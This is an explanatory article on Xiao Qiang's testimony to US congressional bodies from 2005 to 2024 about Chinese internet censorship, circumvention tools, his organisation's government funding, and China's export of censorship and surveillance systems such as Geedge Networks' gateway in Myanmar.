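# Xiao Qiang's testimony to US bodies on Chinese internet censorship and surveillance technology

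## Who Xiao Qiang is and where he has testified

Xiao Qiang is a Chinese-born American human rights activist who studies how the Chinese government controls the internet. He is a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of China Digital Times, a bilingual news website in Berkeley that archives and translates material at risk from Chinese censors. For about two decades he has testified regularly before the congressional committees and commissions that follow China. When he testified in April 2005, China had just over 100 million internet users. It now has more than a billion, and the state's means of controlling what they read and write have grown.

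### From physics to China Digital Times

Xiao, who trained as a theoretical physicist, studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and in 1986 entered a doctoral programme in astrophysics at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He went back to Beijing after the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters there in June 1989, and then left physics for full-time activism. From 1991 to 2002 he ran Human Rights in China, a New York organisation, according to the biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published for his 2017 appearance. He kept his Chinese nationality throughout those years and became an American citizen in early 2005.

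He taught China reporting and human rights at Berkeley's journalism school from 2003 to 2009, and later moved to the School of Information. There he runs the Counter-Power Lab, a group of faculty and students that researches technology for getting information past censors. He therefore testifies to Congress as someone who observes censorship and also works on tools against it.

Sources disagree about when China Digital Times began. Some of Xiao's own statements give 2004, but the better date is fall 2003, which appears in the commission's biography. The National Endowment for Democracy's *China Digital Times* (2025), the citation for a 2025 prize, also gives the year as 2003. The nonprofit company that now runs the site dates only from 2012. According to its self-description, the site offers the views of Chinese internet users, an archive of censored or endangered content, and a guide to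 online political language. It has also published leaked orders from propaganda officials to the Chinese media, which give Xiao a kind of evidence that most witnesses lack.

### The bodies that heard him

Only one of the four bodies that have heard Xiao most recently can send a bill to the floor of Congress.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) was created in October 2000. Congressional leaders appoint its commissioners, who are not legislators. According to the page for its *China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy* (2017), the commission's mandate is to report each year on how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws or administrative action. Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. Two months after Xiao's 2005 appearance, the commission urged Congress to spend more on helping Chinese users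 get past the censors, work for which Congress had appropriated $1 million in each of fiscal 2004 and 2005. It also recommended banning American companies from handing over information about Chinese users unless the law compelled them to.

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) also dates from 2000, but its members include senators and representatives as well as executive branch officials. It monitors human rights and the rule of law in China, publishes an annual report and keeps a database of political prisoners. The commission cannot send a bill to either chamber, but its senators and representatives can introduce one themselves, so a witness has a more direct route to legislation there than at the USCC.

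The Senate Foreign Relations Committee amends foreign policy bills, votes on them and sends them to the full Senate. It also handles treaties and ambassadors' nominations. Export controls mostly belong to the Senate Banking Committee, so a witness who asks Foreign Relations for tighter controls is partly asking the wrong committee.

In January 2023, the House set up what is usually called the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party to study the party's strategic competition with the United States. The committee can investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it cannot act on bills.

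| Date | Body | Hearing | Subject of Xiao's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2005 | USCC | China's State Control Mechanisms and Methods | How the state controls the internet |
| 15 February 2006 | Two subcommittees of the House International Relations Committee | The Internet in China: A Tool for Freedom or Suppression? | Censorship and American companies |
| July 2007 | USCC | Access to Information in the People's Republic of China | Control of online information |
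| November 2011 | CECC | China's Censorship of the Internet and Social Media: The Human Toll and Trade Impact | Censorship and users' resistance |
| May 2014 | USCC | Stability in China: Lessons from Tiananmen and Implications for the United States | Online opinion and political control |
| September 2015 | CECC | Urging China's President Xi Jinping to Stop State-Sponsored Human Rights Abuses | Censorship under Xi Jinping |
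| 4 May 2017 | USCC | China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy | Domestic information controls |
| June 2019 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Rule by Fear: 30 Years After Tiananmen Square | Digital surveillance |
| 23 July 2024 | House Select Committee | The Great Firewall and the CCP's Export of its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State | Circumvention tools and AI |

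The list is not complete. Xiao told the commissioners in April 2005 that he had already testified both to Congress and to them.

A witness normally submits a written statement beforehand, speaks for a few minutes, and then answers members' questions. The written statement is the best source for an exact claim, because the spoken remarks and answers are less careful and their transcript can contain stenographer's errors.

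Xiao's written statement and his speech differ in the record of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's State Control Mechanisms and Methods* (2005). The written statement lists six gateways between China's networks and the global internet, while the transcript of his speech reads "six researchers in nine main gateways". He wrote that the internet police had set up departments in more than 700 cities and provinces since 2000. In his speech, he added that the common estimate of 30,000 officers was too low. He conceded "I don't have statistics" and instead cited a web search for the Chinese term for the force, which had returned more than a million pages. This is weak evidence for the number of officers, since the search counted only pages that mention the police. In its own findings, the commission gave the number only as tens of thousands.

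### Terms the testimony depends on

Xiao uses "Great Firewall" in two senses. The narrow sense refers to the filtering system at China's network border, which stops users inside the country from reaching foreign sites such as YouTube. The broad sense covers all of China's online censorship, including the deletion of posts on Chinese platforms. He distinguished the two at the start of his remarks in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *The Great Firewall and the CCP's Export of Its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State* (2024), and gave an official Chinese name for the border system, the State Data Cross-Border Security Gateway. The distinction matters for policy because bypassing the border filter does not restore posts that domestic platforms have removed.

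Censorship limits what people can say or read, while surveillance collects information about what they do. Xiao's 2005 written statement gives an example of each: the police could block an internet address, and they also had software to find "subversive" words in emails and trace a message to the computer that sent it. Surveillance also makes censorship easier, because someone who expects the police to trace a post may never write it.

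A circumvention tool is software that lets a user reach blocked websites, and the best-known kind is the virtual private network, or VPN. Ordinarily, a filter at the border recognises a request for a blocked site and breaks the connection. With a VPN, the user's device opens an encrypted connection to a server abroad, which fetches the page and returns it through the same connection. The filter can detect traffic to the server but not which site the user is visiting. Censors search for these servers and block them, and developers then have to find new ways to disguise them.

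Xiao's later testimony also deals with export controls and sanctions. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or before sending them to certain buyers. The Commerce Department keeps the best-known list of such buyers, the Entity List. Sanctions, which the Treasury mostly runs, freeze the assets of named people or companies or forbid dealings with them. For example, if Commerce puts a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras on the Entity List, American firms need a licence to sell it chips, but the listing alone does not stop them from buying its cameras. If the Treasury freezes the company's assets, Americans generally cannot buy from it or sell to it.

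### US government money

Xiao advises Congress on spending in a field where government grants fund much of his own work. China Digital Times, where he is the salaried president, received $1,790,629 in government grants in the year to September 2024. This was 79 percent of its $2,279,558 revenue, according to the tax return reproduced on Siviq's nonprofit data page, *China Digital Times Inc*. Contracts brought in another $467,301, and all other donations came to $5,067. Xiao addressed the Select Committee during that financial year.

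China Digital Times had also depended on government grants earlier. Intellispect's *China Digital Times Inc* shows a return, apparently for the year to September 2021, with $2,146,892 in government grants out of $3,143,749 in revenue, or 68 percent. The share is approximate because Siviq gives a higher revenue for that year, about $3.48 million. Private foundation funding has included $150,000 from the Open Society Foundations, according to Cause IQ's *China Digital Times*.

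The organisation spent $1.79 million of federal money in the year to September 2024, including $1.29 million under a State Department programme for democracy, human rights and labour, according to the federal audit summarised in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 346538* (2025). The auditors reported no problems that year, but they had in earlier years. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 49005 (2022-002)* (2023) records that the organisation's schedule of federal spending had left out more than $500,000, and that the auditors had raised the same weakness in 2020 and 2021. Management accepted the finding and promised quarterly checks.

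Another large funder is the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private nonprofit that Congress established in the 1980s and still largely funds. Cause IQ lists one NED grant to China Digital Times of $1,016,304. Because NED's money is mostly federal, adding it to the government totals above could count some of the money twice. The State Department has also funded the Counter-Power Lab. The lab belongs to the university, so China Digital Times's accounts don't show how much the lab received.

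House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants related to the subject of a hearing, and records of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, such as *The PRC's Universal Periodic Review and the Real State of Human Rights* (2024), also include a disclosure form. The grant money should not count much against Xiao where he describes censorship, since other researchers can test the filters and compare the leaked orders with what Chinese media publish. It counts for more where he asks Congress to fund the field, so it helps that Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the same request at the 2024 hearing with less to gain. Cooper called for a "moonshot" on internet freedom. He cited an estimate that Beijing spends about $10 billion a year on surveillance and control, and put American spending on internet freedom at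 far less than 1 percent of that. The third witness, Nat Kretchun, had a stake much like Xiao's because he worked for the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that pays for circumvention and privacy tools with money from Congress.

Both of China Digital Times' main federal funding sources came under threat in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump paused nearly all foreign aid for 90 days. A review then ended most programmes of the State Department's human rights bureau, as ChinaFile's *To Ensure a More Sustainable Future, Human Rights Work on China* recounts. The bureau runs the programme listed in China Digital Times' 2024 audit, though it is unclear from this whether that grant was cut. In February the Treasury froze payments to NED, The Wire China reported. NED then told several China-focused groups that it had suspended their funding indefinitely, according to The New York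 Times' *Cuts to U.S.-Backed Rights Groups Seen as a Win for China* (2025), which named China Digital Times among NED's grantees.

The break with NED did not last, or at least was not total. Kindora's *Supporting Democracy Advocates at Risk* lists NED's most recent reported grants, including $1,026,720 for China Digital Times, the largest after those for NED's four core institutes. Kindora labels the grants 2026, but the underlying tax return probably covers the year to September 2025, and part of the money may predate the freeze. NED also gave the website its Democracy Award in 2025, and NED's *2025 Annual Report* describes increased support for networks focused on China. Whether the website still had a NED grant in the summer of 2026 is harder to establish, because NED's *Grant Listings* (2026), which cover grants active on 15 July, withhold details that could identify recipients at risk.

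The State Department was also still offering money for this kind of work in August 2026. Its open call for human rights programmes on China, *DRL FY 2025 China Programs* (2026), had the same programme number as the grants in China Digital Times' audit. DevelopmentAid's *DRL FY 2025 China Programs* (2026) lists a budget of $8,880,116 and awards of between about $2 million and $2.5 million each, enough for roughly four organisations.

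## Testimony up to 2017: how censorship works and how users resist it

Between 2005 and 2017, Xiao described to Congress how the Chinese state makes private companies do much of the censoring. He also argued that users were gradually weakening the system. His description of how censorship works has proved more accurate than his optimism about users' resistance.

### How an order becomes a deleted post

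In *The Development and the State Control of the Chinese Internet*, Xiao (2005) counted 37 laws and regulations on the internet since 1994. Among other things, they outlawed information that harmed "the honor and interests of the state", a phrase the police could apply to almost anything. Internet companies had to keep subscribers' details for two months and give them to the authorities on request. Xiao's Berkeley project had also obtained a list of more than 1,000 words that Chinese forums automatically rejected, including "dictatorship", "truth" and "riot police".

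Two years later, in *Access to Information in the People's Republic of China*, Xiao (2007) described what each agency did. Two main bodies were in charge of content. The Central Propaganda Department, part of the Communist Party, keeps the media to the party's line. The State Council Information Office, part of the government, had counterparts in each province and city and oversaw every website that published news. The Ministry of Information Industry registered websites and built the Great Firewall's border filters. The Ministry of Public Security could arrest offenders, and its internet police could order a hosting company to warn or close a site.

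Control of companies began with licensing. Under rules issued in September 2005, sites needed the Information Office's approval to carry news, and most could only reprint what official media had already published. Even owners of small private sites had to register their real name, address, phone number and email address, which the ministry checked.

The state then held companies responsible for what their customers wrote. Guangdong province, for example, required every section of an online forum to have a named person in charge of its contents, and the authorities would hold both that person and the forum to account for any forbidden post. Officials sent out lists of taboo topics, but Xiao told the commissioners that these covered only a small part of what was censored. Companies wrote most of their own lists, guided by their own judgement and informal talks with officials. This arrangement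 costs the state little, and it encourages companies to delete too much because deleting too little puts their business at risk.

Both software and people deleted posts. Keyword filters caught the listed terms, and human monitors read posts for sensitive material. Sina, one of the largest Chinese web portals, had a team reading blog posts at all hours.

By 2011 Xiao had accounts from inside the companies. A senior manager at a large portal told him anonymously that propaganda officials sent instructions at least three times a day, according to his written statement in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China's Censorship of the Internet and Social Media* (2012). An executive at Sina called monitoring the company's "biggest headache". Sina Weibo, the company's Twitter-like microblogging service, then had 250 million users and hundreds of human monitors. Sina emailed its editors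 new guidelines every hour. Users who broke the rules could be warned or lose their accounts.

Deterring users made deletion easier. In 2005 eight universities began requiring students to use their real names on campus forums. Wuhan University's forum, which had drawn up to 10,000 users at peak times, fell to about 1,000. The ministry looked into extending the rule to blogs in late 2006 but gave up after a public outcry and resistance from blog companies. The retreat was temporary, since Xiao's 2014 statement lists real-name registration among the existing controls on social media.

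### The trade argument

Congress first worried that American internet companies were helping the censors. In February 2006, Xiao was on a U.S. House of Representatives witness list with executives from Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. By the CECC hearing of November 2011, another complaint was that China had shut American internet companies out. China had blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Chinese imitators had taken their place.

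Gilbert Kaplan, a trade lawyer representing the free speech group First Amendment Coalition, argued that this broke China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's agreement on services, China had promised in many sectors to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. It also had to publish its rules and let companies appeal against official decisions. China had published no rules for blocking websites, and a blocked company had nowhere to appeal. The case was hard to prove because much of the policy was unwritten and the companies that could show losses feared retaliation if they came forward.

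Ed Black, who headed a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook, suspected that China's blocking was simply protectionism. He said China had blocked American services while Chinese services carried the same banned content. He compared pursuing censorship as a trade issue to prosecuting Al Capone for tax evasion.

Xiao gave a more political explanation. He wrote that Beijing could not trust American companies to enforce its rules because they were outside the state's control. He stressed politics again in 2017, when he told the USCC that Beijing always puts security and politics ahead of economic interests. The motive affects which remedies could work, because tariffs can outweigh a commercial advantage more easily than a perceived threat to the party's rule.

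In October 2011, before the witnesses spoke, the US Trade Representative used a WTO transparency rule to ask China who decides to block a website, on what criteria, and whether the owner can appeal. Kaplan said that no WTO member had used the rule before, and that if China failed to answer, Washington could open a formal dispute and eventually put duties on Chinese goods. By 2017 Washington had not brought a WTO case over the firewall. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, noted in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy* (2017) that the Trade Representative had labeled the firewall a trade barrier in a 2016 report. The label carried no penalty. Kaplan also wanted the CECC to commission an estimate of American losses, which he put in the billions of dollars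 without hard data. In 2017 Roberts was still asking for research on the economic cost of censorship.

In his own recommendations in 2011, Xiao focused on funding rather than trade, asking for money for circumvention tools and for projects that monitor censorship and restore access to deleted material. During questions, he also backed the demand that China disclose its rules, arguing that censorship works best when people do not know what they are missing.

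Efforts to change the companies' conduct achieved little. Chris Smith, who chaired the 2011 hearing, had first introduced a Global Online Freedom Act in 2006 and planned to try again. It would have made companies disclose what they censored in countries that restrict the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Freedom in China* (2018) found that no one had introduced a bill on global internet freedom in the Congress then sitting. After the 2006 hearing there was also a push for companies to resist government pressure together under a voluntary code. In 2017 Xiao said this had not worked well, and that foreign companies seeking the Chinese market behaved like Chinese ones "or maybe even worse".

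### Coded language and blocked words

Users can evade a keyword filter by writing something that means the forbidden word but does not match it. Chinese suits this because many of its words sound alike. Officials justified censorship with the slogan of a "harmonious society", so users joked that a deleted post had "been harmonised". The Chinese for "harmonise", *hexie*, sounds like the word for river crab, and "crab" is also slang for a bully. Pictures of crabs spread as a silent protest that keyword filters could not detect. The "grass mud horse", an invented animal whose name sounds like an obscenity, became the mascot of users who wanted free expression. By 2011 China Digital Times had a translated glossary of more than 200 such terms.

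Censors learn the codes too, as the blocked search terms for the killings of 4 June 1989 show. Xiao (2019), in *Rule By Fear*, reported that his team had documented more than 264 Tiananmen-related phrases blocked on Weibo since 2011. They include "64", for the sixth month and fourth day, and substitutes such as "May 35" (May has 31 days, so the thirty-fifth would fall on 4 June) and "8x8", "square of 8" and "65-1", which all equal 64. Weibo also blocked ordinary words that people had used to discuss the event, including "that day", "today", "candle" and "mourn", so the filter also stops people who are searching for something else. The blocking probably spread from the date to the codes and then to ordinary words, but Xiao's list has no dates to confirm this order.

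When censors block a search term, posts containing it may stay up, but people who do not already follow the author can no longer find them by searching. Xiao told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that officials feared users would gather scattered reports of an event into a single picture.

His team finds blocked terms by trial and error and from users' reports. This method misses any term that nobody thinks to try and can miss a block that ends before anyone tests it. It also reveals little about posts that contain no blocked terms but that human monitors remove for their meaning.

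The other main evidence is leaked directives. Officials often give these orders to editors and website managers by word of mouth, and journalists or others then post them online. *Fear and Anger on the Chinese Internet* (Xiao, 2014) gives totals for both collections, which Xiao updated in later testimony.

| Year of testimony | Leaked directives | Blocked Weibo search terms | Terms about Tiananmen |
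|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | No total given | Over 820 | No total given |
| 2014 | Over 2,600 | Over 2,400 | 155 |
| 2015 | Over 2,600 | No total given | No total given |
| 2017 | Over 2,700 | Over 2,500 | 157 |
| 2019 | No total given | No total given | Over 264 |

The collections are much better evidence of what censors target than of how much they remove or how fast censorship grew. The totals barely changed between 2014 and 2017, although Xiao himself said the controls tightened sharply in that period. One possible reason is that leaking had become more dangerous. In 2014 the authorities charged the journalist Gao Yu with leaking state secrets. The jump in Tiananmen terms by 2019 could reflect more blocking, more testing, or both.

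The case of the artist Ai Weiwei shows both how censorship works and how users resist it. In 2011 the government gave him a $2.4 million tax bill, and he asked the public for loans to pay it. On 2 November the State Council Information Office told all websites to delete everything about the appeal, and Weibo blocked more than a dozen related words and phrases. Supporters spread the appeal through email, private chats and closed forums. Within ten days about 30,000 people had sent him 8.7 million yuan (about $1.37 million). The censors largely removed the subject from public view but did not stop people who already cared about it from organising.

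### What the censors delete

How much criticism the censors tolerate is a matter of dispute. Gary King of Harvard and his co-authors, who included Roberts, found that they delete calls for collective action but leave simple criticism alone. Xiao agreed in 2014 that preventing collective action was a priority. From the leaked directives and deleted posts, however, he concluded that censors also worked hard to suppress six other kinds of material:

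- unfavourable information about top leaders and their families
- direct challenges to the legitimacy of the political system
- details of how the police, the army and the censorship system work
- people and organisations that stand for opposition, such as the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the Falun Gong movement
- reporting that departs from the party's line, for instance on elections in Taiwan
- major historical events, including the famine under Mao Zedong and the 1989 protests

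Xiao said that his observations complemented King's study, and to a large extent they do. His leaked directives show that officials wanted certain subjects gone, which is strong evidence that some subjects are off limits even when nobody is calling for a protest. The directives are weak evidence about what happens to ordinary criticism, which King's finding concerns, because officials have no reason to write orders about posts they are willing to tolerate.

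A case from 2017 supports Xiao's account. Luo Fuhe, a vice-chair of China's main political advisory body, proposed faster access to foreign websites to help science and the economy. He accepted that the state should block hostile sites, and he did not call for protests. Propaganda officials still ordered websites to find and delete coverage of the proposal.

Another case fits King's finding better. In May 2014, shortly after police detained the human rights lawyer Pu Zhiqiang, the actress Zhang Ziyi recommended a South Korean film about a human rights lawyer to her 20 million Weibo followers. Censors deleted large numbers of messages supporting Pu, but Zhang's hint stayed up.

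Xiao and Roberts differed more over how many people notice censorship. In 2014 Xiao wrote that it had caused "massive resentment" and made users "angry, but not afraid". Roberts, who sat on the same panel as Xiao in 2017, also found in her surveys that few people were afraid to get past the firewall and that many whose posts had disappeared were angry. But most users were barely aware of the system. In her survey of urban residents, only about half of internet users knew that the firewall existed, and surveys put VPN use among urban residents at 3 to 5 percent.

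Roberts explained this with three methods of censorship she called fear, friction and flooding. The state mostly saves fear, meaning punishment, for prominent people such as journalists and activists. Everyone else faces friction, the extra time and money it takes to reach blocked material, and flooding, in which the state posts distracting material to drown out bad news. Because friction looks like a slow connection or a missing page, many people blame a technical fault.

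People do make the effort to get around censorship when they lose something they already use. Roberts and a colleague estimated that millions of people downloaded VPNs when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages doubled that day.

Xiao had based his view partly on the growing numbers of deleted posts and of people using circumvention tools. Both measures over-represent people who have noticed the censorship and object to it, so Roberts's surveys are the better guide to the general public. In 2017 Xiao himself said that many educated users treat censorship like smog, which they dislike but feel they can do nothing about.

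### What changed under Xi Jinping

In his 2014 statement, Xiao described a move from deleting posts to arresting their authors. Police had detained well-known online commentators, and state television had broadcast forced confessions. He asked Congress to give more support to internet freedom and to urge President Obama to press for the release of prisoners including Pu and Liu Xiaobo, who died in custody in 2017.

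In September 2015, days before Xi Jinping's first state visit to the United States, Xiao presented the change as a deliberate policy. According to Xiao (2015), in *Urging China's President Xi Jinping to Stop State-Sponsored Human Rights Abuses*, Xi had taken charge of a top-level internet security committee and treated the internet as an ideological battlefield. The government had also created the agency now called the Cyberspace Administration of China. After a chemical explosion in Tianjin killed at least 173 people that August, the agency issued an order, which Xiao quoted, that websites use only copy from the Xinhua news agency and other approved sources and not gather information themselves. Other orders required the media to keep economic news positive after a stock market crash, and a financial reporter confessed on state television to causing panic with a negative story.

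The state had also begun to act against websites abroad. Xiao cited research by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab on an attack tool the researchers called the Great Cannon. It intercepts web traffic and redirects it to a chosen site to overwhelm its servers. In March 2015 it hit two pages on GitHub, an American site where programmers share code. One belonged to the anti-censorship group GreatFire.org, and the other was a copy of The New York Times's Chinese site. The researchers reported "compelling evidence" that the Chinese government ran the tool.

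Xiao's request that year was his most demanding so far. He wanted Obama to insist that future political and economic relations depend on improvements in human rights.

At a hearing in May 2017, Xiao reported further rules. A cybersecurity law passed in November 2016 required companies to monitor their networks more closely and give data to investigators. Two days before the hearing, the Cyberspace Administration had extended news licensing to apps, blogs and accounts on the messaging service WeChat. A campaign against unauthorised VPNs had also begun that year. Xiao's Berkeley lab had found that 1,382 of the world's 10,000 most visited sites were blocked in China.

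He also described the "Fifty Cent Party", a nickname for people the government organises, and often pays, to post on its behalf. He said leaked emails showed that the Communist Youth League had mobilised more than ten million students for such work. In his account, they praised policy, attacked public intellectuals and monitored other users. Roberts and her co-authors estimated that government workers wrote about 448 million posts a year under false names, and found that the posts mostly praised the government to distract readers from bad news. The two accounts differ on how much the posters argue with critics, but both describe a government that posts material as well as removing it.

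This time Xiao recommended only that Congress "significantly increase" its internet freedom funds. The money would pay for circumvention technology, research on threats to internet freedom, and work against repressive internet laws.

### His expectations for the internet

In 2005 Xiao said that technology was "not sufficient" to open China's political system, but that it would "definitely play a powerful role" once larger changes began. In 2007 he said the state's control of the internet's political effects had so far been "quite effective". But he also cited a protest over a chemical plant in Xiamen, where users had called on people to "take a walk", code for a street march.

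Xiao was most confident in 2011, when he wrote that a new generation of users with democratic values "will certainly change China's future course", though he told Tim Walz, a member of the commission, that nothing was a "silver bullet". Kaplan, the trade lawyer, predicted instead that China would be "very successful in controlling the Internet" and that the internet would not open up Chinese society, a forecast that later evidence supports better than Xiao's.

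In 2014 Xiao still saw people losing their fear of the state, even as arrests increased. His 2015 statement contains no such prediction. In 2017 he conceded "a clear decline in the lively discussion of social causes" and said only that it "remains to be seen" whether the state could keep up its controls in the long run. Yet he also told the commissioners that the erosion of the party's old ideological and social control was "underway", repeating a sentence from 2007 almost word for word. This claim is hard to test, since he made it in both years even though censorship was tighter in 2017.

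In 2017, a commissioner asked Xiao what would happen if China lifted its controls altogether. He replied that the party's monopoly on power would not last long. He expected the controls to continue "probably for a decade or so". Most of that decade has now passed, and the controls are still in place.

In June 2019 he told senators that he too had once held "strong hope" that the internet would help turn China into a democracy. Instead, China's rulers had grown richer through trade and refused any political liberalisation. He still believed Chinese people's pursuit of their rights had gone too far for the government to reverse, but he now warned that digital technology was also strengthening the state.

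## Testimony since 2019: surveillance technology, export controls and sanctions

In June 2019 Xiao asked senators to act against the companies that build China's surveillance systems. Until 2017 he had mostly asked Congress for money to help Chinese users get past censorship.

### The "digital totalitarian state"

In his *Testimony before the U.S.-Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2019), Xiao said China had more than 200 million surveillance cameras and a facial recognition database covering almost all of its 1.4 billion people. He said the state also had software that could identify people on phone calls by their voices, that it was collecting DNA on a large scale, and that officials were working on a nationwide Social Credit System to assess everyone's conduct.

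The danger he described comes from combining these tools. Someone has to watch the footage from a camera, but software with a face database can identify the people in it, and data analysis can link them to phone and travel records. Xiao told the senators that artificial intelligence would let the state monitor and manipulate the whole population while singling out individuals, and would help it stop opposition in advance. He concluded that China was on its way to building the world's first "digital totalitarian state".

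That was a forecast. The term is stronger than "digital authoritarianism", the term used for China's model in a report the U.S. Senate printed during the same Congress. An authoritarian government suppresses opposition, while a totalitarian one tries to control people's whole lives, including what they think.

The tools were real, and the number of cameras has since grown. At the 2024 hearing Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, cited an estimate of 500 million, half the world's total. But a camera count is weak evidence of how many cameras feed facial recognition software. Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund told the same hearing that life under surveillance varies greatly from place to place. He called Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, "an entirely different world", with a nearly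 complete system for collecting and cross-referencing data. Many people elsewhere live under softer controls that they may hardly notice. Xiao's phrase therefore fits Xinjiang much better than the rest of China.

Xiao wanted the United States to "widen its focus to the entire Chinese surveillance tech industry", presumably beyond Huawei, and disrupt the industry's supply chains. The Commerce Department had put Huawei, a telecoms company, on the Entity List three weeks earlier. Xiao's statement named no companies or components to target, so it did not identify the American goods that the industry could not do without.

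### Social credit

Xiao's description of social credit has proved less accurate than the rest of his list. The system is a loose collection of blacklists, rewards and record-keeping rules run by courts, ministries and cities, and much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes, honour contracts and meet safety standards. China has never had a single national score for its citizens. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates the regulations, and Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, both found that the popular picture of a score based on total surveillance was wrong. Some cities tried points schemes for residents, but these usually had little effect on people's lives.

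The best-known penalties for individuals come from a court blacklist of people who have not complied with a judgment, often by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains. The list can also hurt critics of the government. The investigative journalist Liu Hu, for example, could not buy a plane ticket after losing a defamation case.

In Xiao's defence, he was describing a system under construction, and official slogans encouraged the most alarming reading. Four years later Paul Scharre (2023), an American defence analyst, gave a similar account to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He quoted Xi Jinping's goal that the untrustworthy should be "unable to move a single step", which is evidence of what officials wanted rather than what they built.

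The error only slightly weakens Xiao's wider argument, because the police do not need a social credit score to track someone by face or phone. He also stopped relying on it, and did not mention social credit in his 2023 article on surveillance exports or his spoken testimony in 2024. When a member asked at that hearing about China's digital currency, Xiao said that it had not yet spread as widely as the government wanted, but that its users would have "zero privacy" from the state. He added that payment companies already cut people off as a punishment, but gave no example.

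### Venezuela, Myanmar and Fang Binxing

Xiao's 2019 statement said only in general terms that China was exporting its methods. Xiao (2023), in *China's Role in Global Digital Repression*, said at least 63 countries had received Chinese surveillance technology, a figure from a 2019 study by political scientist Steven Feldstein. Scharre's figure was at least 80, and Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told the 2024 hearing it was over 80.

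These totals show how widely Chinese companies sell, but they cover very different things. A city that buys street cameras has not necessarily bought an internet censorship system. Xiao's article also counted 202 data centres and 56 undersea cables among the overseas projects of 12 Chinese technology companies. Such infrastructure could give China access to data, but it does not censor anything by itself. The two cases he described to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in July 2024 are more useful because both concern systems for controlling a country's internet.

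The first was Venezuela. In November 2020 the Treasury froze the US assets of China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned defence electronics company. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions CEIEC for Supporting the Illegitimate Maduro Regime's Efforts to Undermine Venezuelan Democracy* (2020), CEIEC had supported the Venezuelan government's cyber operations since 2017. It had supplied software, training and experts, including to the state telecoms company CANTV, which controlled 70 percent of the country's internet service. The Treasury called the package a "commercialized version" of the Great Firewall.

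Xiao reported this sanction accurately, though little public evidence supports it. The Treasury said CANTV had blocked news sites and sent people who wanted to volunteer for humanitarian aid to a fake website that collected their personal details, but it did not say which of these acts depended on CEIEC's equipment. Space War reported that Beijing called the sanctions a "pure pretext to suppress the relevant Venezuelan and Chinese companies".

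The second case was Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. Xiao said the junta had just installed a system to intercept and decrypt web traffic and block VPNs, and that the system came from "the same company that the U.S. just sanctioned". He said the company's chief scientist was Fang Binxing, the engineer known as the father of the Great Firewall.

Xiao was right about Fang's involvement but named the wrong company, confusing two separate systems. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024), published a month before the hearing, traced the system Xiao described to Geedge Networks, a private Chinese firm founded in 2018. The activist group linked CEIEC to a proposed system for tracking people's locations. Radio Free Asia's *Activists accuse 2 Chinese companies of helping junta control the internet* (2024) had also distinguished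 between the two companies. Fang has ties to both, as co-founder and chief scientist of Geedge and as a former chief scientist of China Electronics Corporation, which owns CEIEC.

In September 2025, more than 600 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge and an associated laboratory. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reconstructs Geedge's project in Myanmar from the company's technical documents, test records and messages. Geedge ran a pilot there between June and November 2022. The documents suggest that the system was later installed in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet providers and gateways, and they name Fang as leading the work.

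The main product, Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits inside the providers' networks and examines the data passing through. It can decrypt some traffic. Where it can't, it analyses how the traffic behaves, which may be enough to identify a VPN. Officials at a command centre can then set a rule that blocks the VPN at every provider. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging service Signal. The system can also locate a phone user by linking their internet activity to a mobile phone mast.

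The leak does not show that CEIEC supplied any of this. Justice For Myanmar writes in its 2025 report that CEIEC "has supplied" the location-tracking system, but it relies on its own 2024 investigation, in which it called the system "proposed". CEIEC's tracking deal in Myanmar is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against Geedge.

The leaked files strengthen Xiao's broader claim that China exports the technology of the Great Firewall. *Exporting the Great Firewall*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes the evidence for such exports before the leak as circumstantial or uncertain. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) lists Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Myanmar as clients. The files also point to a fifth country, which researchers have not identified. Five documented clients are far fewer than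 80, but they are much better evidence of exported censorship.

### What Xiao recommended in 2024

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Witness Testimony* (2024) includes a written statement from Xiao, which he told members contained six recommendations. Four of them can be identified from the hearing transcript and from MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology:

- restrict American investment in Chinese companies that play a crucial role in large-scale censorship, surveillance and manipulation
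- sanction individuals who play a significant role in developing or applying the technology
- blacklist universities and research institutions that work on it
- support new circumvention technology and decentralised AI tools

Xiao also told the committee that the United States should work with allies to compete with Chinese technology companies around the world, but it is unclear whether this was one of the six.

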